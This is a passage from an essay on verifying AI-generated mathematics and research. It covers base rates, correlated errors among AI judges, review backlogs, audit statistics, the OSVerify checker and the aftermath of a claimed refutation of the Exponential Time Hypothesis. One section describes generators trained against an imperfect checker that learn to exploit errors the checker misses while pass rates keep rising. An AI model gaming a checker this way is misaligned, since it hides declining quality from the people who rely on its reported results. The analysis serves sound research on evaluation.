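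Stronger models can still be more reliable overall because they write fewer wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B were right 20% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 6% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. But a false-positive rate measured on one model may greatly understate the next model's rate.

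### Adding a second filter

A second filter with the same rates can check the 68 accepted claims. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, it passes about 18 of the 19 right claims and two or three of the 49 wrong ones, which raises the share that is right to 88%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 68 and the share stays at 28%.

| Base rate | Right after one filter | Right after two filters with independent errors |
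|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 42% |
| 2% | 28% | 88% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |

Most pairs of filters share some errors, because a mistake that is hard for one checker to catch is often hard for another. The second filter's false-positive rate on the wrong claims that passed the first therefore matters more than its overall rate. If it passes half of those 49 claims, the share of remaining claims that are right rises only to 42%.

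Errors that no filter can detect limit how reliable the accepted claims can be. If 1% of the 980 wrong candidates contain such an error, about ten will get through no matter how many filters people add. Even if the filters never rejected a correct claim, only about two thirds of the accepted claims would be correct.

AI judges share many errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine made almost no difference on these problems, but it helped on a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

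Shared errors can also mislead people who rely on the majority view in the literature. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models a question on which some papers report careful, independent work and the rest copy the same AI model's answer. If the careful papers are right 80% of the time and the model is wrong, the majority view is wrong once more than 37.5% of papers copy the model, because fewer than half of all papers are then right (80% of the remaining 62.5% is 50%). Publishing more papers in the same proportions doesn't help.

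### Drawing more candidates

Generating ten times as many candidates multiplies both the right and the wrong ones by ten. Out of 10,000 candidates, the filter passes 190 right and 490 wrong, so the share of passing candidates that are right is still 28%.

Making many attempts at a single problem has the same limit. Suppose someone makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes the filter, which is 6.8% in this example. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right answer is

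(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Multiplying the share of accepted answers that are right by the chance that at least one answer passes gives 1.9% for one attempt, 14% for ten and 27% for fifty. The result never exceeds 28%, however many attempts are made.

If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, so more attempts always help. Lean's kernel comes close to this for the steps of a proof.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of being right. In practice, systems solve the easy problems first, so later answers come mostly from hard problems, where each attempt is less likely to be right. More attempts can therefore reduce the share of accepted answers that are right. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute each attempt used, and it was zero for some weak models.

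*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) calls a similar effect the contamination trap. As a system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and a filter that never improves eventually accepts more new errors than new discoveries. For at least half of the accepted claims to be right, the share of false claims the filter accepts, f, can be at most pt/(1 − p), where p is the base rate of true claims and t is the share of true claims it accepts. With t at 95%, the limit is 1.9% for a base rate of 2% and 0.19% for a base rate of 0.2%.

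### Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated

Some filters score each candidate, and people pick the one with the highest score. The winner is usually worse than its score suggests, because a candidate is more likely to come first if its score is too high.

Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and so do the judge's random errors. On average, half of the winner's lead is then due to error:

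| Number of candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With more candidates, the winner is better, but its score also overstates its quality by more. A second judge with independent errors would give the winner of the larger contest a score of 2.3 on average, so a new score is a much better estimate of its quality than the winning score.

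The result is worse if very high scores come mostly from the judge's errors. In Iyengar's data, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time on competition mathematics. On the science questions it was right only about 43% of the time, slightly less often than an answer picked at random from those a single AI judge accepted.

### The same argument about published research

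*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the base-rate formula to science twenty years before AI wrote papers in large numbers. The filter is a statistical test, t is the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect), and f is its significance level, usually 5%.

Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A study with 60% power should detect six of the ten, but it would also give positive results for about 5,000 variants that have no effect. Only about 12 in every 10,000 positive results would be true.

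Two common practices raise the false-positive rate. Researchers may adjust an analysis until it gives a positive result. If they turn 10% of the negative results positive, the rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. Several teams may also test the same idea, and only the positive results may attract attention. If ten teams test an effect that does not exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will report it. Someone who runs an AI data analyst ten times and reports only the run that worked creates the same problem, although the runs are unlikely to be fully independent.

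Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false findings are more common than many people think. But they called the argument partly circular, because Ioannidis's assumptions prevented even good studies from providing strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work for any significance level and that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples. The formula is sound, but showing that most findings are false also requires good estimates of the base rate and bias. The formula also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out, whereas many real effects are a matter of degree.

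Repeating a study adds another filter. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that a positive finding is more likely to be true if repeated studies are also positive. In the schizophrenia example, the odds that an effect is real start at about 1 to 10,000, and each independent positive study multiplies them by 12. It therefore takes four such studies before the effect is more likely to be real than not.

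### When the backlog grows

An expert still has to check the 68 claims that pass the first filter. At 40 hours each, this takes 2,720 hours. If 1,000 new candidates arrive every month, that is full-time work for about 17 people.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate how many reviews it takes to find one right claim:

Reviews per right claim = 1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

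In this example, it takes 3.6 reviews, or about 143 hours. Without the filter, it would take 50 reviews, or 2,000 hours.

Let N be the number of candidates that arrive each month, s the share that pass the filter, h the expert hours each one needs, and H the expert hours available each month. The backlog grows without limit if

N × s × h > H

If experts have 2,000 hours a month, they can review 50 of each month's 68 claims. The other 18 join the backlog, which reaches 216 after a year. Even when experts have slightly more time than they need on average, claims can wait a long time if many arrive at once.

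Kallel and El Louadi argue that mathematics is heading for such a backlog because N is rising while h and H stay the same. They assume H is fixed only for the next few years, since more mathematicians are learning to use proof assistants. The hours per claim can also fall, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement experts had checked in advance.

A stricter filter reduces the backlog but rejects more of the right claims, so the best setting depends on how much expert time is available. Suppose the stricter filter passes 80% of the right claims and 1% of the wrong ones. About 26 claims then pass, 16 of them right. With only 1,000 hours a month, experts can read 25 claims. About 15 of those would be right after the stricter filter, but only seven after the looser one. With 2,720 hours, the looser filter is better because experts can read all 68 claims it passes and find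 19 right ones.

The growing number of claims may itself reduce the time reviewers offer. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which reviewers offer more time when they expect it to establish more valuable results. Editors cannot see a paper's quality directly, so they rely partly on its scope, because weaker researchers used to find ambitious work hard to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, editors direct more review time to weak papers. Reviewers then achieve less per hour and may offer fewer hours. If editors could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would not have this effect.

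The evidence that this has happened is weak. Achim cites industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers probably accepted at least as many in total. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, long before AI could write papers.

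### When a source is not worth reading

Let V be the value of finding a right claim and c the cost of checking one, both measured in hours of a reader's time. If p is the share of a source's claims that are right, checking them is worthwhile only if

pV > c

For example, if a right claim is worth 1,000 hours and any claim takes 40 hours to check, then p, the share of claims that are right, must be above 4% for checking to be worthwhile. A rational reader with no filter will therefore ignore a source with a base rate of 2%. Checking 1,000 of its claims would take 40,000 hours, and the 20 right ones would be worth only 20,000.

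A quick test can make the same source worth reading. Suppose the test takes an hour per claim and has the error rates of the filter above. Then 6.8% of claims need a full check, so the average time spent per claim is about four hours, while the average value found is 19 hours. Some tests are simple enough for authors to do themselves. The Journal of Number Theory advises people who think they have proved Fermat's Last Theorem to try their argument for n = 3 and n = 7.

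The formula uses the value of a correct claim to one reader, which may be much less than its value to everyone. A whole field can benefit when one person checks an important proof, but that person does all the work. Readers acting in their own interest will therefore check too little.

Kuhle adds the option of trusting a claim without checking it. If relying on a wrong claim wastes D hours, checking is better than trusting only when (1 − p)D exceeds c. With D at 400 hours, readers ignore sources that are right less than 4% of the time, trust those that are right more than 90% of the time, and check the ones in between. If competition for their attention raises c to 200 hours, they check only sources that are right 20% to 50% of the time. They then ignore unknown authors and trust established ones without checking. The range of sources they check widens again if AI reduces the effort of checking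 faster than the effort of writing.

The base rate of a source can also fall because its best contributors leave. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how this can destroy a market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

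If careful authors get no more attention from readers than careless ones, they have less reason to take care or to keep using the same outlet. The outlet then gets worse and loses more readers. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) makes the related argument that when there are too many claims to check, authors can gain more by improving whatever reviewers score than by making their work more accurate.

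The comparison with cars is imperfect, because an owner knows when a car is bad, but someone who writes a wrong proof often believes it is correct. A guarantee helps in both cases, so a Lean proof with a clear statement is worth checking even if its source is usually wrong.

Mathematicians have long had this problem with amateur proofs of famous conjectures. According to The Irish Times' *Maths discoveries by amateurs and distractions by cranks*, learned societies and journals received so many bad ones that they began rejecting all amateur proofs unread. Such a rule saves time but can exclude excellent work. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk in India, sent his results to three leading mathematicians, and only G. H. Hardy recognised their importance.

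Even a mathematician with a good reputation may not get a proof read. Louis de Branges had already proved one famous conjecture when he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The strange case of Louis de Branges*, in the London Review of Books, reports that mathematicians told reporters they could safely ignore it, though none claimed to have read it. Mathematicians never accepted the proof, but their response shows that readers may judge a claim by how similar claims have turned out, as well as by who made it.

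### What a clean audit shows

People who ignore or trust a source won't notice if its reliability changes. They can guard against this by checking a random sample of its claims from time to time.

Suppose experts check 60 randomly chosen claims from a trusted source and find no errors. If 5% of the source's claims were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. At 95% confidence, the audit rules out error rates above about 5% but not an error rate of 4%. *Missing data as data* explains that, in general, if n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

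Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks that find no errors. At 40 hours each, that is 12,000 hours. Higher confidence requires more checks. At 99% confidence, 60 such checks rule out only error rates above about 7.4%.

The rule assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they miss half of them, 60 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. The claims must also be sampled at random, whereas the errors found in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were ones that readers happened to notice. Checking several claims that depend on the same lemma provides less evidence than checking the same number of unrelated claims. The result applies only to the version of the AI system that produced the sample.

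Auditing rejected claims is even harder. In the original example, the filter rejects 932 candidates, only one of which is right. Experts who check 60 of them at random have about a 6% chance of finding it. Testing the filter on claims already known to be right is an easier way to estimate how many right claims it loses. Nie and colleagues set their filter's threshold this way. This method works only if the known claims are similar to the new ones, and a filter may recognise familiar results more easily than new ideas.

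## AI systems as reviewers

OSVerify, the filter that Nie and colleagues tuned on known claims, is an AI system. An AI reviewer can start reading a proof as soon as it arrives, so checking proofs could in principle take as little effort as generating them.

AI systems already take about as long to check a proof as to write one. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu of Stanford estimates that, as of November 2026, OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a proof or a paper. Rethlas, an agent that writes proofs, also takes one to five hours on a problem whose solution has a simple logical structure. First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half for each solution. The main question is how many errors the AI check misses.

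### Ways to use a model as a checker

The simplest method is to give a model the problem and a proposed solution and ask whether the solution is correct. Nie and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model from OpenAI. It rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions on two of their three benchmarks.

Another method is to show the proof to several models in turn. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong with it. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because different models make some of the same mistakes.

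A panel vote collects many separate verdicts on a proof from one model and rejects the proof if enough of them are negative. Suppose each verdict has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, independently of the others. If one negative verdict out of 16 is enough for rejection, the panel rejects 81% of correct proofs. Requiring all 16 to be negative would save almost all of them, but the panel would then accept every wrong proof that received even one positive verdict.

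More votes don't correct an error that a model makes consistently. If a model accepts a particular wrong proof nine times out of ten, a thousand votes will only measure that tendency more precisely. On a set of competition problems, the panel rejected 41% of wrong solutions with 16 votes and 40% with 64.

### How OSVerify works

OSVerify separates the search for errors from the confirmation of each error. Nie and colleagues expected a model to be better at judging one specific objection than at deciding whether a whole proof is right. The system works in four steps:

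1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again unless it is already short enough. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. The proposer, a model that looks for errors, concentrates on one piece at a time and lists anything that might be wrong. It can still see the problem and the rest of the solution.
3. The validator, a second role that the same model can play, considers each proposed error separately. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and does so 16 times.
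4. OSVerify takes the proposed error with the most "substantial" votes and rejects the solution if that number reaches a threshold.

For example, if three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 votes, the solution's score is 15. The system uses the maximum instead of the average because one serious error invalidates a proof. False alarms from the proposer do little harm, since the validator should dismiss most of them.

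The aim is to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the correct ones, such as 5%. Correct proofs of hard open problems are rare, so rejecting one is usually worse than reading an extra wrong one.

### Results on known solutions

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions, by people and AI systems, to the 20 First Proof problems. The researchers used weak models to imitate a checker that could not reliably solve the problems itself.

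This table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b when it could lose at most 5% of the right ones:

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | Lost too many right solutions | 54% | Lost too many right solutions |
| Vote of 16 | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

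For the last row, the researchers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors labelled as serious or not. None of these errors came from First Proof, so the small improvement on FirstProof-Eval suggests that some of the training carries over to research mathematics.

If only 2% of incoming proofs were right, experts without a filter would review an average of 50 proofs to find a right one. The formula for reviews per right claim, applied to the FirstProof-Eval figures, gives about 34 reviews after the vote, 23 after OSVerify and 20 after the trained version. The filters would help, but experts would still spend most of their time on wrong proofs.

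These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they scored the methods. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 right solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions in Putnam100 and wrongly rejected two of the 50 right ones. The vote could not reject any solutions, because even a unanimous panel of 16 was not enough to meet the 5% limit safely.

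The samples are small. Wrongly rejecting two of 50 correct solutions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. FirstProof-Eval contains only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows the checker to reject just one of them.

Another experiment supports the idea behind the design. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole solutions from FirstProof-Eval, a wrong solution received more rejections than a right one about 68% of the time. When it judged individual proposed errors, a serious error received more "substantial" votes than a false or minor one about 90% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra had labeled which proposed errors were serious, so the 90% partly measures how well two AI models agree.

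### Errors that earlier AI checks missed

The Manin constant is a whole number that number theorists associate with certain elliptic curves. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On The Manin Constant*, proved a conjecture from the 1970s that it is always 1 or −1. AI models found most of the argument. On 3 October the models produced a claimed proof of the conjecture, but Chi, Liu and Nie found that it showed only that the constant divides another number, the degree of a map onto the curve.

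After the models produced a full proof, Chi ran 12 independent checks on it with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the proof passed all 12. Liu then ran OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a false claim.

The draft's claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rational numbers differently for each prime p. But the curve's equation can have coefficients that are not rational, so there is no reason for the series to have rational ones. The mistake affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A second run, with GPT-6 Astra, found nothing more.

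If each of the 12 checks had independently had a 50% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about one in 4,000. With a 20% chance each, it would still have been only 7%. The checks must have been poor at spotting this error or have missed it for the same reasons, so the 12 passes were much weaker evidence than they looked.

The *Notes* describe a similar case. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and raised no objections, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again.

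Liu and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems, including one on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint that OpenAI's own AI review had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision.

This suggests that OpenAI's 17 corrections to its 722 October manuscripts in the first four days seriously undercount the errors. It doesn't show that nearly all 722 contain mistakes, because the 11 were not a random sample. The two counts also measure different things, since a mistake can be worth correcting without threatening the theorem. And readers can't infer from 11 confirmed mistakes how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

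Liu helped build OSVerify, wrote the *Notes* and co-wrote the Manin paper, so these cases are not independent reports. People are also more likely to write about a checker when it finds an error. The cases are good evidence that ordinary AI reviews can repeatedly miss serious errors, but weaker evidence of how often OSVerify catches them.

A generator and a checker can share errors because they learned the same false belief from similar training data, or because they are the same model. A checker that sees the generator's reasoning may also be too easily convinced by it. Rethlas avoids this by giving its checker only the finished proof and its references. But withholding the reasoning does not correct false beliefs that the model learned in training.

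AI may be better at checking proofs written by people than proofs written by AI, because people's mistakes probably differ more from its own. For example, according to the statement on AI use in *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026), the author devised the main argument and then asked ChatGPT to audit it. ChatGPT found a problem in the proof of one theorem and suggested the repair that the author used.

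### How much better models judge than generate

A model often produces a correct answer among many attempts but cannot identify it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap by generating 100 answers to each question. The gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100, minus the share for which the checking method picks a correct one.

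They used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. These are averages over four test sets:

| How the final answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68% |
| Ask the model to check its own answers | 68% |
| Take the most common answer | 72% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 AI checkers | 88% |
| A perfect checker | 92% |

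The model's checks of its own answers did not improve the results, even though at least one answer was nearly always correct. Weaver, the researchers' own method, closed most of the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it by giving more weight to more accurate checkers.

Weaver estimates those accuracies mostly from how often the checkers agree, using known answers for only about 1% of the questions. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let d be how much more often a checker accepts a correct answer than an incorrect one. If two checkers make independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts, which measures how far they agree beyond chance, is p(1 − p)d₁d₂. Three checkers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown values of d.

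The calculation overestimates checkers' accuracy if they share errors, because accepting the same false answers makes them agree more often. Weaver did well despite this risk, but it was tested on questions with short final answers. A research proof can reach the right conclusion by a wrong argument, so its checker has to find the faulty step.

The results from 2025 and 2026 agree that asking a model to grade its own work may add little, while combining different checkers or giving the model a narrower question can help a lot. Both studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026, so their percentages are out of date, but the Manin case shows that strong models can still miss the same error many times.

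Even a small rate of missed errors matters in a long proof. The *Notes* describe a run of the agent system Danus whose final theorem depended on 499 intermediate results that an AI checker had accepted. If each accepted result had a 0.1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 499 was false would be about 39%. Liu warns that with a weak checker, false lemmas can accumulate until they ruin the whole run.

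### Training against an imperfect checker

AI companies can also use a checker to train the generator by rewarding it for each proof that passes. This makes the generator produce more of whatever the checker accepts, including proofs with mistakes the checker misses.

A simple model shows the danger. Suppose that 2% of a generator's proofs are right, and the checker passes 95% of them. Another 97% contain a mistake that the checker usually catches, and it passes 5% of these. The remaining 1% contain a mistake that it never catches, so it passes them all. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

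| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong, usually caught | Wrong, never caught | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 97% | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 63% | Under 1% | 37% | 96% |
| 20 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 98% |
| 50 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 99% |

Training the generator to pass the checker helps a lot at first because it removes the obvious mistakes. After that, it slowly makes the generator worse, because the checker rejects a few correct proofs but accepts every proof with the hidden mistake. The pass rate rises steadily throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

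Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for the truth and trained other models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the imitation's scores kept rising, while the original's rose and then fell.

Developers can keep a second checker out of training and compare its scores with those from the training checker. If the generator's scores rise on the training checker but fall on the second, the generator has probably learned to exploit errors that the training checker misses. This test works only if the second checker doesn't miss the same errors. Lean's kernel mostly avoids this problem for the steps of a proof, but a generator could still learn to exploit a badly written formal statement.

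### AI reviews of scientific papers

Early tests of AI as a reviewer of scientific papers went badly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. When the researchers repeated the test eight times, models rarely found the same errors again.

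By December 2025 the results were much better. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on published papers about AI. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor. This 83% is not directly comparable with the earlier 6%, because the earlier test counted a reported mistake as wrong unless it matched an error already on the list, while here experts judged each one. The 83% also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

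In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with a human referee's about as much as two referees' comments overlapped with each other. On papers from Nature journals, the overlap was about 31% between GPT-4 and a referee and 29% between two referees. On papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, the figures were 39% and 35%.

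GPT-4 agreed with human referees about as often as the referees agreed with each other. This is a low standard, since two referees mostly raised different points. The agreement also doesn't show that GPT-4's comments were right.

ICLR tried a more limited use of AI in 2025, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* An AI system gave private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews, pointing out vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and they adopted over 12,000 suggestions. Researchers who compared the original and revised reviews without knowing which was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial is evidence that AI can help human referees, but it did not test whether AI can replace them.

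### Who checks the checker

AI checking could plausibly keep pace with AI generation. The same companies' models do both jobs, so models that get better at generating usually get better at checking too. Checking also improves with more computing power if the system uses it to find and test specific errors. A weaker model in a well-designed system can find errors that stronger models miss, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Manin proof.

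An AI reviewer's objections are also fairly easy for people to check. An expert can confirm a fault in a hundred-page proof by examining only the step that the reviewer flagged.

To confirm an AI checker's verdict that a proof is right, someone has to read the whole proof or have it formalized. People can therefore measure a checker's false alarms much more easily than the errors it misses. On FirstProof-Eval, even the trained version of OSVerify passed 38% of the wrong solutions, which researchers know only because people had already graded them.

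Those human grades can be wrong too. Nie and colleagues re-examined 42 Hard2Verify solutions that expert annotators had classed as right and found that five were wrong. One of the five included the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. But if you cut a square into an upper and a lower half, then cut only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops at the horizontal one, where only two rectangles have a corner.

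A perfect checker would have rejected those five solutions, which the annotators had wrongly labeled correct. Measured against the original labels, it would have appeared to reject 12% of the correct solutions and so failed the 5% limit.

Some researchers also use AI to grade AI reviewers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, and used other models to judge the results because experts were hard to recruit. Using models as judges makes testing cheaper, but an error that all the models share would not show up in the scores.

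Idrissi accepts that AI checkers may become more reliable than people at particular tasks, and thinks mathematicians should then change their practices. But he asks how anyone would know a checker was still reliable if people stopped checking it, since an update or a new subject could change its performance.

Experts could test an AI checker by auditing random samples of the proofs it accepts. An audit needs the same number of checks whether the checker has accepted ten thousand proofs or a million, so the experts' work would grow with the number of new models and subjects rather than the number of proofs.

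## Relying on claims that are not yet settled

A claim can go years without a thorough check, and people often want to use it sooner. Mathematicians use unproved conjectures by proving conditional theorems, which have the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is this conclusion". The proof of a conditional theorem is complete even though the conjecture is unproved.

If a theorem assumes a conjecture and someone later proves the conjecture, the theorem's conclusion follows with no more work. If someone refutes the conjecture, the theorem is still valid but useless, and its conclusion may be true or false.

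The best-known unproven assumption in computer science is that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes tens of thousands of equivalent problems, such as finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and if P and NP differ, no such method exists.

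### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

That assumption doesn't determine how slow the best methods must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger one about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so as to meet a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs, so the base can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. A stronger version, SETH, was that the best possible base approaches 2 as the conditions get longer.

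Theorists used the two hypotheses to show that many other problems are hard. Some of these problems seem to need exponential time. Others, such as finding k mutual friends among n people, have a small parameter k, and the number of steps is n raised to a power that grows with k. SETH also implies limits on how fast computers can solve everyday problems that they already solve fairly quickly.

One of these is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and if SETH is true, no algorithm can take only n^1.9. The proof starts with a formula in N variables, splits the variables into two halves and lists the 2^(N/2) settings of each half. The formula has a solution if a setting from the first list and one from the second together satisfy it. The proof then turns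 the search for such a pair into an edit-distance problem on two strings of length about 2^(N/2). An n^1.9 algorithm would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which would contradict SETH.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n) steps. For any fixed c > 0, this exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough, so ETH and SETH are both false. The n required is far larger than any real input. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer can store.

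Lance Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity two days later that the conclusions drawn from ETH and SETH may still be true. But some are now known to be false. Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined, can be rewritten as 3-SAT without adding many variables, so the new algorithm also solves it in less than exponential time.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is a good example of how to trace the effects of a refutation. It checks the problems it studies and finds none that the refutation is known to affect. Most of them require the chosen vertices to be connected, and the natural way to express this in a formula uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new algorithm's exponent is about n√(log n) log log n, which is larger than n, so trying all 2ⁿ sets of vertices would be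 faster.

### Replacing the failed assumption

Many of the old results still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or in the number of steps given by replacing 0.99 with any other fixed power below 1. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't contradict SH, because dividing n by √(log n) reduces it less than dividing it by any fixed power of n would.

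A known method turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into the problem of finding a loop that visits every vertex exactly once in a graph of about s² vertices drawn without crossing edges. An algorithm that solved the loop problem in 2^(N^0.4) steps on N vertices would therefore solve the 3-SAT problem in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, contradicting SH. The same argument rules out 2^(N^c) steps for every c below 1/2. The limit from ETH was slightly stronger, because it also ruled out exponents such as √N/log N.

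That small difference matters in some problems. One is to find a clique, a set of vertices all joined to each other, with one vertex from each row of a k-by-k grid of vertices. There are kᵏ choices, or 2^(k log k). ETH implied that no algorithm could be much faster than checking them all, but SH does not rule out one that takes 2ᵏ steps. Szeider has proposed assuming the old limit for this problem directly.

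Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a safer assumption than ETH. FPT ≠ W[1] means roughly that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in an n-vertex graph in time that grows as the same fixed power of n for every k. ETH implies this assumption, but the assumption could be true even if ETH is false. Molter recovers many of the old limits from it, though they only rule out algorithms that meet an extra technical condition.

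The limits on edit distance are harder to preserve. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives them from a hypothesis that other researchers proposed this year about a special family of formulas. The derivation is sound, but the hypothesis has had little testing. Choosing a new assumption because it implies the old conclusion adds no evidence for either.

| Earlier result | Assumed | Position in late 2026 |
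|---|---|---|
| Independent Set takes exponential time in the number of vertices | ETH | False |
| Finding a loop through N vertices of a graph without crossings takes about 2^√N steps or more | ETH | Slightly weaker limit if SH is true |
| Finding k mutual friends among n people takes n to a power proportional to k | ETH | Still follows from Szeider's grid assumption |
| Edit distance can't be computed in n^1.9 steps | SETH | Follows from a new, little-tested hypothesis |

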